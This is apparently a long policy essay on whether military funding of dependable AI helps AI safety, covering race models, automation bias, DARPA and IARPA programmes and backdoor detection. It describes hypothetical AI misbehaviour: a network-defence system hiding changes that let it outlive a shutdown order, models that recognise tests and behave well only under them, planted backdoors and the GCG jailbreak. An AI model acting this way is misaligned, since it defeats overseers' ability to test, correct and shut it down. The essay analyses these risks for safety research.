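People who expect military demand to help AI safety have a strong reply to this argument. Making an AI serve anyone, including humanity as a whole, requires the ability to give it aims and to correct it when something goes wrong. Armed forces want this ability too. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum "does emphasize the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability".

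The reply is most convincing about shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI may have an incentive to resist human override whatever goal it has acquired, even if the intended goal was ordinary. The convoy planner, which aims to get ammunition to the front, will deliver less if an officer switches it off. A method that made the planner accept shutdown could be just as useful in a hospital or a power company, and an army has good reason to pay for one.

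Much the same is true of correction and fidelity to instructions. If the planner followed new orders faithfully, an officer who saw convoys on the farm tracks could tell it to stop, and engineers could then change the aim that had caused the trouble. The rule on suppliers may affect who makes the change and how quickly, but any developer would value the ability to make it.

However, better steering does not improve the choice of aims. The general who wanted a list of journalists would only get a more accurate one. Engineers could train the system to refuse unlawful orders, but it would then have an aim that its commander could not remove, and a mistake in that aim would be harder to correct. Protection against a reckless commander therefore has to come largely from courts, legislatures and other officers.

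The reply also does not cover behaviour that operators do not understand, because people correct only what they notice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) examines a supervision method that scores each step of a model's reasoning. The evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that it would detect an AI pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

Suppose a system defending a military network changes 10,000 settings in one night. Each change has a plausible explanation, and the network remains secure. An officer can read the log, reverse any change and order the system to shut down. But a few of the changes together would let the system keep running after a shutdown order. The officer has no reason to give that order, because every result he can see is good.

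## The case that dependable military AI adds to the danger

An officer who sees only good results from an AI system will probably give it more to do. For this reason, some people think military demand makes AI less safe. They accept that testing and research can make each use of a weapon safer, but they expect armed forces to respond by using the weapon more often, fielding it sooner and adopting more powerful versions.

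### More uses at a lower failure rate

The expected harm from a weapon's failures is the number of uses times the failure rate times the average severity of a failure. Suppose an army uses a targeting system 1,000 times a year and it fails twice per 1,000 uses, for an expected two failures a year. Engineers then correct a fault and halve the failure rate to 1 in 1,000. Commanders who had kept the system for emergencies start to use it routinely, 3,000 times a year, and the expected number of failures rises to three.

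If failures stay equally severe, total harm falls only if use grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate shrinks. In this example the failure rate halves, so total harm stays the same if the army doubles its use to 2,000 times a year. Failures may also become more severe, because commanders give a trusted system more important work. If each failure did twice as much damage, that would cancel the improvement even if use stayed the same, and any growth in use would increase total harm.

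People can disagree about how much use will grow and what the extra uses will replace. The 2,000 extra attacks might have happened anyway, with tired crews making 3 mistakes in every 1,000. The army would then have had 2 + 6 = 8 failures a year before the improvement, compared with 3 now. The argument works only if the better system leads to attacks that would not otherwise have happened, or replaces something safer.

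The argument also assumes that armed forces will hold back weapons they distrust. If the army would use the faulty system 3,000 times anyway, correcting the fault cuts the failures from six to three. The Patriot's history partly supports each side. The US Army ran it in automatic mode in crowded airspace without good evidence that this was safe, but the Air Force stopped the batteries from firing after they had shot down two friendly jets. Use did depend on trust, but trust fell because of accidents rather than test results. The Pentagon's current preference for speed also suggests that many systems will enter service whether or not they are dependable.

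The calculation is less reassuring for misalignment, because engineers can correct only the faults they find. Suppose each use also carries a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome, in which the system turns against its operators, and no test can detect this risk. Correcting ordinary faults makes the weapon more reliable but leaves that chance unchanged, so tripling its use raises the expected number of such events from 0.001 to 0.003 a year.

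A fixed chance per use is a crude model of misalignment, because a misaligned system might wait for a good opportunity and act only once, in every unit at the same time. The danger would then depend less on how often the army used the system than on how much it had put under the system's control.

### How far people rely on a tested system

Trust can also raise the failure rate itself, because operators who trust a system may catch fewer of its errors. Suppose the targeting system proposes 20 wrong targets in every 1,000 and its operators reject 18 of them, so 2 wrong attacks go ahead. Engineers then halve the number of wrong targets to 10. If the operators now trust the system so much that they reject only 7 of the 10, 3 wrong attacks go ahead.

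Psychologists call excessive reliance on machines automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for it in a military setting with a survey experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented adults in cities.

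Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in an obscured picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback and then did ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The text described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for this task or still going through it.

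Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by about 1.7 percentage points, and the effect for human analysts was similar. The effect of describing the AI as tested was larger among people who had got every practice round right. They changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time for the tested AI and 16 per cent for the untested one. The description made less difference to people who distrusted AI in general.

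These effects are small, but the study's design makes them more troubling. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether each suggestion was correct, regardless of how the adviser was described. The "tested" AI was therefore no more accurate than the other one, and people relied on it more because of its label.

People with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers to follow it. They did so 25 per cent of the time, according to the study's statistical model, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. If soldiers are similar, a short course on AI could increase their reliance on it, and only a thorough one would reduce it.

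The experiment provides some evidence that a reputation for testing increases reliance, but the effect is much too weak to produce the reversal in the targeting example, where the share of errors that operators miss triples. Participants were also often right to change their answers. But they were members of the public who had read one sentence about a system they had never used. A crew that has watched a machine get things right for months may trust it far more, as the Patriot crews did.

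### A model of a race

A state may also use a gain in safety to move faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of pressure with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

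The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster. The number e measures enmity and runs from 0 to 1. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose n teams have all chosen the same level of safety. A team that lowers its own level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e if the AI works, so the expected gain is s × e × ε/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

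s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity it is zero. Nobody in the model wants a disaster, yet two bitter rivals accept even odds of one.

The chance of disaster for the two rivals rises to 67 per cent if each knows its own capability, and Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information usually makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify this with a model in which the better competitor may lose through bad luck. If two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. In their model,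 public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory. A government that published its test results might therefore reassure or alarm a rival, depending on how close the two were.

### When a safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues kept safety technology fixed, but their model is easy to extend, and the effect of an improvement in that technology depends on what it does. Suppose it makes precautions less of a burden, so that complete safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one. A team then gains only half as much speed by cutting safety, and the two bitter rivals both choose complete safety.

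Now suppose the improvement makes carelessness less dangerous, reducing the chance of disaster by a fifth at every level of precaution, s. The rivals respond by cutting their precautions from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent. The improvement would have to remove more than half the danger to make the race safer than it was at the start.

Military assurance can make precautions easier to take, as faster testing does, or make unproven software less dangerous to use. The safety system on the X-62A, the experimental F-16 that AI has flown, has the second effect, so its team could fly new versions of the software within hours. The faster pace was worth the risk because the system protected the aircraft so well. A partly effective system might only have encouraged the team to fly worse software.

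*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a longer race with a similar result. Two states each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which may rise by chance between periods. In each period, a state can wait or try to field a version of the technology, up to the most powerful one it knows how to build. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, unless the state has reached level 3, where it can field any version safely. The winner receives 0 and the loser −e, while a disaster gives both −1.

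In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low (e = 0.3) and the states start at levels 2 and 1. If fielding the most powerful available version carries a 25 per cent risk of disaster, both states wait. The example's settings then imply an overall risk of about 4 per cent by the end of the race, assuming the states settle on the most cautious behaviour that neither would want to abandon. If safety research cuts the 25 per cent to 15, both states field their most powerful versions at once, and the overall risk rises to about 16 per cent. Even a cut to just over 5 per cent would leave the race slightly more dangerous than before the research.

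Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They apply it to fully autonomous weapons, which they say the major powers had avoided fielding for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. Partial advances in safety might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to field. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on a less powerful version that states might choose instead. Waiting conflicts with the hope that defence-funded safety research will benefit everyone, because that depends on sharing the results.

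However, risk compensation can only occur if states are holding back to begin with. When enmity is high, they may already be fielding their most powerful AI systems, in which case making those systems safer simply lowers the risk. The argument that safety research backfires is therefore weakest in the fiercest rivalries. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a related model, makes a similar point about companies, which have less room for risk compensation if they already work at the limit of performance.

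People do seem to cut corners on safety when they compete. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race game based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and they chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. This fits another result from Stafford and colleagues, that a race between bitter rivals can be more dangerous when a capable state has fallen behind than when the race is close. The game carried no risk of real disaster, so it is weak evidence about how governments would behave.

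A state also need not treat safety as something to trade for speed at the best available rate. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, so better technology gives it more safety for the same sacrifice. Rules that fix how much testing a weapon must pass could have this effect on an army, as long as officials did not relax them whenever the technology improved. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing towards very capable AI serves a state's interests at all, partly because racing makes rivals more likely to race too.

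### Accidental escalation

People who favour military assurance can reply that dependable systems make accidental wars less likely. Stafford and colleagues give the example of an AI adviser that wrongly concludes from intelligence data that an enemy is about to attack, and recommends striking first. Such a warning system runs all the time, so improving it cannot lead its owner to use it more often, and a lower rate of false alarms means fewer false alarms. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows how severe a single failure could be, so preventing such failures may be the best reason to want dependable military AI.

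If governments trust their warnings more, they may leave less time for human judgement, or none, which could cancel the safety gained from more reliable warnings. Stafford and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal that the United States consider a fully automated system to detect a nuclear attack and retaliate. They warn that ideas for making automated nuclear command more reliable may lead countries to take greater risks overall.

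Some military systems are also more dangerous when they work reliably. If one state's AI could reliably find another's nuclear missiles, the second state might launch them early in a crisis for fear of losing them. An AI that often failed to find the missiles would create much less of this pressure. Better testing cannot remove the danger, because it comes from the AI working as intended.

### Research that makes models more capable

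The remaining worry is that research funded as dependability work also makes AI systems more capable. In the joint-product model, the state's purchase yielded a usable military and some safety for everyone, but capability may be a third product. If nobody knows how to give an AI system the right aims, a more capable system can do more harm in pursuing the wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an often-discussed example. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones the raters preferred. This makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

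Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far safety and capability overlap. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They weighted the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on various safety benchmarks.

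A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly; researchers use it to study the supervision of advanced AI | 0.89 |
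| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | The model gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 0.79 |
| GCG | The model resists text that a program has optimised to get past its safeguards | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | The model does not simply repeat the answer its user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | The model lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

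"Safetywashing" found that about half of the AI safety benchmarks it examined largely tracked general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. A defence ministry could mistake one for the other in good faith. If it ordered a more truthful model and measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks that tracked capability, a contractor could meet the requirement by supplying a larger model.

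But these correlations show only that more capable models do better on some safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. They also come from 2024 chat models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which companies have since replaced several times. Ren and colleagues advised researchers to check the correlations again as training methods changed. They left out transparency and several other areas that had no established benchmarks, so their results provide little evidence about the interpretability research that the White House has called for.

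The low correlations support the reply that some safety work adds little capability. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it expresses 70 per cent confidence, and one measure of calibration had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. Calibration would be very useful to an officer deciding whether to act on a model's advice.

Only some of the robustness that armed forces want comes with general capability. Among image-recognition models, general accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with success on difficult natural photographs, but −0.42 with resistance to images that an attacker had subtly altered. Drones may therefore get better at seeing through fog as companies build better models for their own reasons, while resistance to deliberate deception is likely to need separate research. To avoid paying for progress that would happen anyway, a defence agency could check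 before funding a project whether larger models already do better on the same test without any new method.

Sycophancy may be the best candidate for such funding. A general who is determined to attack needs advisers who will tell him that the bridge is down. The more capable models in the study were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so an army that chose among them by capability alone would have got a more sycophantic adviser.

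## What defence research money has bought

Defence agencies were funding research on dependable AI years before the White House proposed a new programme in 2025, so there is a record of what such funding produces. The best-known American programmes belong to DARPA and to IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder.

| Programme | Dates | Military problem | What researchers have made or are making |
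|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (DARPA) | 2017–2021 | Users had to act on a model's advice without knowing the reasons for it | Models and displays that show the reasons for an output |
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | From 2018 | Vehicles contained neural networks that ordinary certification could not cover | Verification programs and runtime monitors |
| GARD (DARPA) | From 2019, due to wind down in fiscal 2024 | An enemy could deceive a model by altering its inputs | Defences and public testing tools |
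| TrojAI (IARPA) | From 2019 | An enemy could plant a hidden fault during training | Detectors, and public sets of sabotaged models |
| AIQ (DARPA) | From 2024 | Test results did not show how a model would perform elsewhere | Mathematical guarantees of what a model can do |
| SABER (DARPA) | From 2025 | The Pentagon lacked a red team for AI on the battlefield | A red team with its own tools |

The agencies' announcements mostly leave out the cost. Intel, which led one of the GARD teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, called its share a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort and gave no figure.

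DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015, and the research ran for four years from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Some teams built models that were easier to explain and ways of presenting the explanations. Others studied the psychology of what makes an explanation useful (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). Explanations helped users most when the AI was wrong, but reading them took effort that could make users worse at the task.

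Assured Autonomy combined proofs made before a vehicle enters service with monitors that check it in use. One test case was a neural network that used a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) addresses a limit of the trial counts described earlier. If the imagined munition has made 3,000 clean dives in valleys, the Army would like to know how it would perform in forests. AIQ's researchers are testing whether mathematics and better measurement can guarantee an answer.

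DARPA (2019) introduced GARD with the example of a slightly altered stop sign that a person could still read but a self-driving car's model mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences were each designed for particular attacks, and DARPA wanted broader ones. The programme's main public tool, Armory, lets researchers test a defence against known attacks and then change the scenario to see whether the result holds. Armory relies on a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside the programme (DARPA, 2021) and which GARD improved. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA also passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office.

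In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, DARPA requests tools that a red team can use to attack whole ground and air systems outside the laboratory. A doctored photograph that deceives a model on a computer may have no effect on a moving drone with several sensors, and the red team can find out only by attacking the drone itself.

### Scoring a backdoor detector

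IARPA's TrojAI programme concerns the sabotage of AI models. An enemy who can add a few examples to a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. A backdoor could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The model would pass its tests unless the test pictures included the patch.

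NIST, the US government's standards institute, helps run the evaluations and uses traffic signs to explain the problem. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misreads any stop sign with a yellow square.

One way to find such a fault is trigger inversion. A program takes clean pictures of stop signs and searches for the smallest change that makes the model label them all as speed limit signs. It repeats the search for every other pair of labels. The program usually has to alter a large part of each picture if the model is clean, but a small square is enough in the sabotaged model. An unusually small change is the sign of a backdoor. Another approach, weight analysis, is to look for traces of tampering in the numbers that make up the model.

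Developers submit their detectors as software, and the evaluators run them on models that the developers have never seen. For each model, the detector returns a probability, p, that the model contains a backdoor. One measure of success is cross-entropy, for which lower scores are better. It is the average of −ln p over the models with backdoors and −ln(1 − p) over the clean ones.

Suppose the hidden set has two models with backdoors and two without. A detector gives the sabotaged models probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the clean ones 0.2 and 0.1. Its score is

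−(ln 0.9 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.9) / 4 ≈ 0.24

A detector that always answered 0.5 would score ln 2, or about 0.69. If the first detector had given the second sabotaged model 0.01 instead of 0.6, its score would have been about 1.26, much worse than always answering 0.5. This heavy penalty for confident mistakes suits an army that would field any model the detector declared clean.

IARPA ran the research as a series of competitions with a public leaderboard, and after each round the evaluators studied the conditions in which the detectors worked. The researchers also found "natural" Trojans, patterns that work as triggers even though nobody planted them. These make sabotage harder to find, but they may be the more interesting discovery for AI safety, because misalignment is also a hidden fault that nobody planted.

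### Labelling the units of an image model

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced another influential method in *Network Dissection* (2017), for finding units in an image model that respond to something a person would recognise, such as a lamp. Each unit in the layers they studied produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds to each part of a picture.

They assembled about 63,000 pictures in which people had marked the areas that showed nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they chose a threshold that its response exceeded in only 0.5 per cent of locations. They enlarged the grid to the size of the picture, marked the area above the threshold and compared it with the area for each concept, adding up the pixels over the whole collection:

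score = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the areas)

Suppose a unit's strongest responses cover 10,000 pixels and lamps cover 12,000, with 2,000 pixels in both areas. The score is 2,000 / (10,000 + 12,000 − 2,000) = 0.10. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, so this one would be a lamp detector unless another concept scored higher. This standard is generous, since four-fifths of the area where the unit responds most strongly contains no lamp.

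They also mixed a layer's units together without losing any information. The network could still have classified pictures just as well, but far fewer of the mixed units matched a concept. A model can therefore contain the same knowledge in a form that this method largely misses.

A label shows what a unit responds to but not what it does. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied models that generate pictures. They found units associated with trees, switched them off, and saw trees disappear from the pictures. Meng, Bau and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They recorded a model's internal states as it processed the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it correctly continued with "Seattle". They then scrambled the building's name, so that the model no longer gave the right answer,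 and restored the recorded states one at a time. The states that brought back "Seattle" showed where the model retrieved the fact.

Alignment researchers still use this technique, now usually called activation patching, to find which parts of a model cause a behaviour. This is probably the clearest case of defence money for dependable AI helping produce a tool for alignment research, because the 2022 paper's acknowledgements include DARPA's Explainable AI programme.

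### Following the acknowledgements

Defence money also helped pay for some influential alignment research outside interpretability. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. This gives the robot a reason to learn from the human's actions and the human a reason to teach. Later work on "assistance games" builds on this idea to explain why a robot's uncertainty about human wishes might lead it to accept being switched off.

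Early verification research had a more civilian origin. The proofs about collision-avoidance networks mentioned earlier came from Katz, Barrett and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017). Its successor, the program Marabou, appeared in 2019.

A more recent example is the GCG attack, the basis of one of the safety benchmarks discussed earlier. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attack adds seemingly nonsensical text to a harmful request until the model complies.

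| Paper | Defence funders in the acknowledgements | Other funders |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | DARPA | Future of Life Institute, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley Deep Drive, National Science Foundation |
| *Network Dissection* (2017) | The Pentagon's basic research office, through the Office of Naval Research | National Science Foundation and technology companies |
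| *Reluplex* (2017) | None | Federal Aviation Administration, Intel |
| *GAN Dissection* (2018) | DARPA's Explainable AI programme | National Science Foundation, MIT-IBM laboratory |
| Marabou (2019) | DARPA | Federal Aviation Administration, National Science Foundation and companies |
| *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) | DARPA, including Explainable AI | Open Philanthropy, Israeli research funders |
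| GCG attack (2023) | DARPA, Air Force Research Laboratory, Army Research Office | National Science Foundation; computing from the Center for AI Safety |

These papers are a small, deliberate selection, so the table does not show how much alignment research overall depends on defence money. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did much of the early work on learning from human feedback, and their employers paid for it.

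The table also includes grants that were not a response to commanders who wanted dependable weapons. DARPA supported *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* through a programme called Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery, and naval money supported *Network Dissection* through a fellowship for basic research. Both grants show that defence agencies can fund alignment research, but only the Explainable AI money clearly links military demand for dependable weapons to the later interpretability papers.

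TrojAI's influence is harder to trace. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a 2022 competition at a leading machine learning conference, set problems similar to TrojAI's and added a track in which competitors designed hard-to-detect backdoors. The resemblance suggests that the two efforts influenced the same field, but does not prove that IARPA's money led to the competition.

### What became of the 2025 proposal

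The programme that the White House proposed in July 2025 now exists as AI Forge. DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, who agreed on a list of research problems.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 of these problems, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Several resemble problems that alignment laboratories study. The steerability challenge covers goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, and the aim is models that stop and seek guidance when they are uncertain and the stakes are high. Another challenge is to build a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on the assumption that the AI inside it may have learnt goals that differ from its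 operator's. A third concerns tests that capable systems can "game" when they learn that they are being tested. It calls for exercises to look for deception and estimates of the risk of rare but catastrophic failures.

Other parts of the list are closer to capability research. DARPA holds that the military benefits of continual learning, in which a fielded model keeps learning from new data, outweigh the risks, so it wants researchers to make the practice secure. If they succeed, armed forces could use systems that change after testing, and such changes are one reason test results are hard to rely on.

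In *AI Forge Program*, a request for information published on 1 June 2026, DARPA expects several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The request also went to alignment researchers through *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Nearly 130 universities responded, according to DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*.

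*About AI Forge*, a page on the website that GovSignals runs for the programme, gives the terms. In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including overheads but excluding cloud computing. Each university may submit only one application per cycle, on one problem, so Berkeley, with its large group of alignment researchers, has as many chances as a university with one interested professor. Independent alignment laboratories cannot lead a project, and the national laboratories cannot take part at all.

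In late August 2026 the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. By late November it described a second cycle, with nine problems and a fourth area, AI assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* includes the control of AI systems that do research and development on their own as one of the nine problems, but lists no awards. DARPA may have chosen projects without announcing them, but 16 months after the White House proposal, AI Forge had produced a good research agenda and no public research results.

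The research that NSPM-11 ordered on its four properties is even harder to track, because the White House set no deadline for it and did not ask agencies to report what they funded. AI Forge would count as such research, but DARPA announced it four days before the president signed the memorandum. No agency appears to have publicly linked a call for proposals, an award or an amount of money to the order.

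In February 2026 DARPA launched CLARA, which aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that engineers can check an AI system's conclusions by proof. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that the agency expects both military and commercial uses. IARPA's five new AI programmes, by contrast, are all intelligence applications, according to *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026). One is meant to use the sounds in a video to work out where it was filmed, and another to interpret slang and coded language. None of the five is meant to detect hidden faults in AI.

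### Small for the Pentagon, large for alignment research

These sums look very different beside the Pentagon's budget than beside other money for alignment. The fiscal 2027 totals below come from Department of War (2026) and the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), and the computing figure comes from Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. All the Pentagon figures are requests, which Congress can change.

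| Funder and purpose | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, everything | Fiscal 2027 | $1,450 billion |
| Pentagon, research, development, test and evaluation | Fiscal 2027 | About $344 billion |
| Pentagon, autonomy, including drones and other uncrewed vehicles | Fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| Pentagon, its own AI infrastructure | Fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion |
| Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, mathematical safeguards for AI | Announced 2024 | £59 million |
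| Open Philanthropy, call for technical AI safety research | 2025, planned over five months | $40 million |
| National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, safe learning-enabled systems | Announced 2023 | $20 million |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners, the Alignment Project | At launch in 2025 | £15 million |

Funding one project on each of the first 15 AI Forge problems at the first cycle's limit of $1.5 million would cost DARPA $22.5 million, plus computing. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the autonomy request for 2026, but more than half of Open Philanthropy's call. One per cent of the autonomy request would be $134 million, over three times the size of that call.

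The comparison is limited because much of the autonomy money would buy aircraft and boats, and because the civilian figures cover different periods and kinds of research. The civilian figures also leave out the AI companies' own alignment teams, which may well spend more than all the public and philanthropic funders together but seldom publish their budgets. Still, the Pentagon could become one of the largest outside funders of alignment research by spending an amount that would barely affect its weapons programmes.

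The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists drones, missile defence and AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon wants money beyond the annual spending bills. Research on how to keep AI under control competes with all of these for funding, so the Pentagon will not necessarily pay for it.

### Would others have paid?

DARPA argues that private industry underfunds the problems AI Forge addresses because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. This supports CNAS's view that companies spend too little on alignment, though DARPA is also making the case for its own programme. But any company that sells AI agents needs secure sandboxes and protection against manipulated data, and DARPA hopes early results will persuade the leading AI companies to invest in the same research.

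The case for defence money is stronger where the work is expensive and brings little academic or commercial reward. TrojAI needed large collections of models, many of them sabotaged, and evaluators to keep some of the models secret. A university team has little reason to spend years making test material for its competitors. The same applies to Armory and the improvements to its software library, because a grant for a new attack rarely pays for maintaining other people's tools.

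The evidence is weakest for the individual papers. Philanthropists already supported the group behind *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and might have covered DARPA's share. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley opened in 2016 with a grant of more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy. *Reluplex* shows that civil aviation and a chip manufacturer were willing to pay for verification before DARPA helped to fund Marabou.

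Even if another funder would have paid for a paper, defence money may have increased the total amount of research. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and would support the five best projects it receives, at $2 million each. If DARPA pays for two of them, the foundation can spend the $4 million it saves on the sixth and seventh projects. Those two go ahead because of the defence money, even though their acknowledgements wouldn't mention DARPA. The gain is large if they are nearly as good as the others, but it may be close to zero if the field lacks good researchers rather than money.

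### What the public receives

So far, the public has received a lot from this research. The NIST researchers on TrojAI even released models that had failed to meet the competition's standards, with a warning about their quality. AI Forge expects its projects to use permissive open-source licences, so a hospital or a foreign company could use the resulting software for free. It also requires projects to be "fundamental research", the government's category for work that researchers can ordinarily publish.

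Secrecy is more likely once researchers apply a method to a particular weapon. If SABER's red team found a way to make an American drone attack the wrong vehicle, the Pentagon would have reason to hide it from enemies. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex. In its request for information, DARPA asked universities whether they could do classified research, although the first AI Forge projects do not require it.

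This division could give the public the tools without the evidence of how well they work. A hospital might download a backdoor detector that performed well on TrojAI's leaderboard and never learn that it had missed a backdoor in a military system.

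## Whether military assurance methods work on a misaligned model

Military engineers developed most of their assurance methods for systems with one job, such as recognising a vehicle or keeping an aircraft on a runway. A large general-purpose model can write software, summarise intelligence and plan an operation, and nobody has a full list of what it can do. If it is misaligned, it may also behave well only when somebody is checking it. Each method described earlier relies on an assumption that such a model could violate.

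| Method | Main assumption | Does it hold for a large, possibly misaligned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled trials | The system behaves in tests as it does in use | Not if the model recognises tests |
| Formal verification | Engineers can state the requirement in mathematics and check the whole system | Not for the model, but often for small programs around it |
| Runtime assurance | A monitor can recognise danger in time, and a safe fallback exists | Partly |
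| Red-teaming | The red team is as inventive as the adversary | Doubtful when the model is the adversary |
| Backdoor detection | A compact trigger produces a wrong output that testers can name | Rarely |
| Interpretability | Researchers can find and correctly read the internal states that matter | Partly |
| Assurance cases | Reviewers know which assumptions might fail | Only as far as the evidence allows |

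### A model that recognises the test

Suppose an army is buying a model to handle staff work, and the model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the cases it takes for real. It recognises 99 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. It therefore misbehaves under test only when it fails to recognise the test, which gives a failure rate of

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent

The chance that 1,000 trials all come out clean is

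(1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

So the testers have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If they see none, the 3/n rule would make them 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 0.3 per cent, although in real use it is 5 per cent. If the model could not recognise tests, they would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing no failures in just 100 trials.

More trials would only partly help. In 10,000 trials the model would misbehave about five times, so the testers would almost certainly notice a problem, but they would estimate the failure rate at 0.05 per cent, a hundred times too low. Engineers might then train the model on those five failures. This could remove the bad behaviour or make the model better at recognising tests, and the testers might not be able to tell which from another 10,000 trials.

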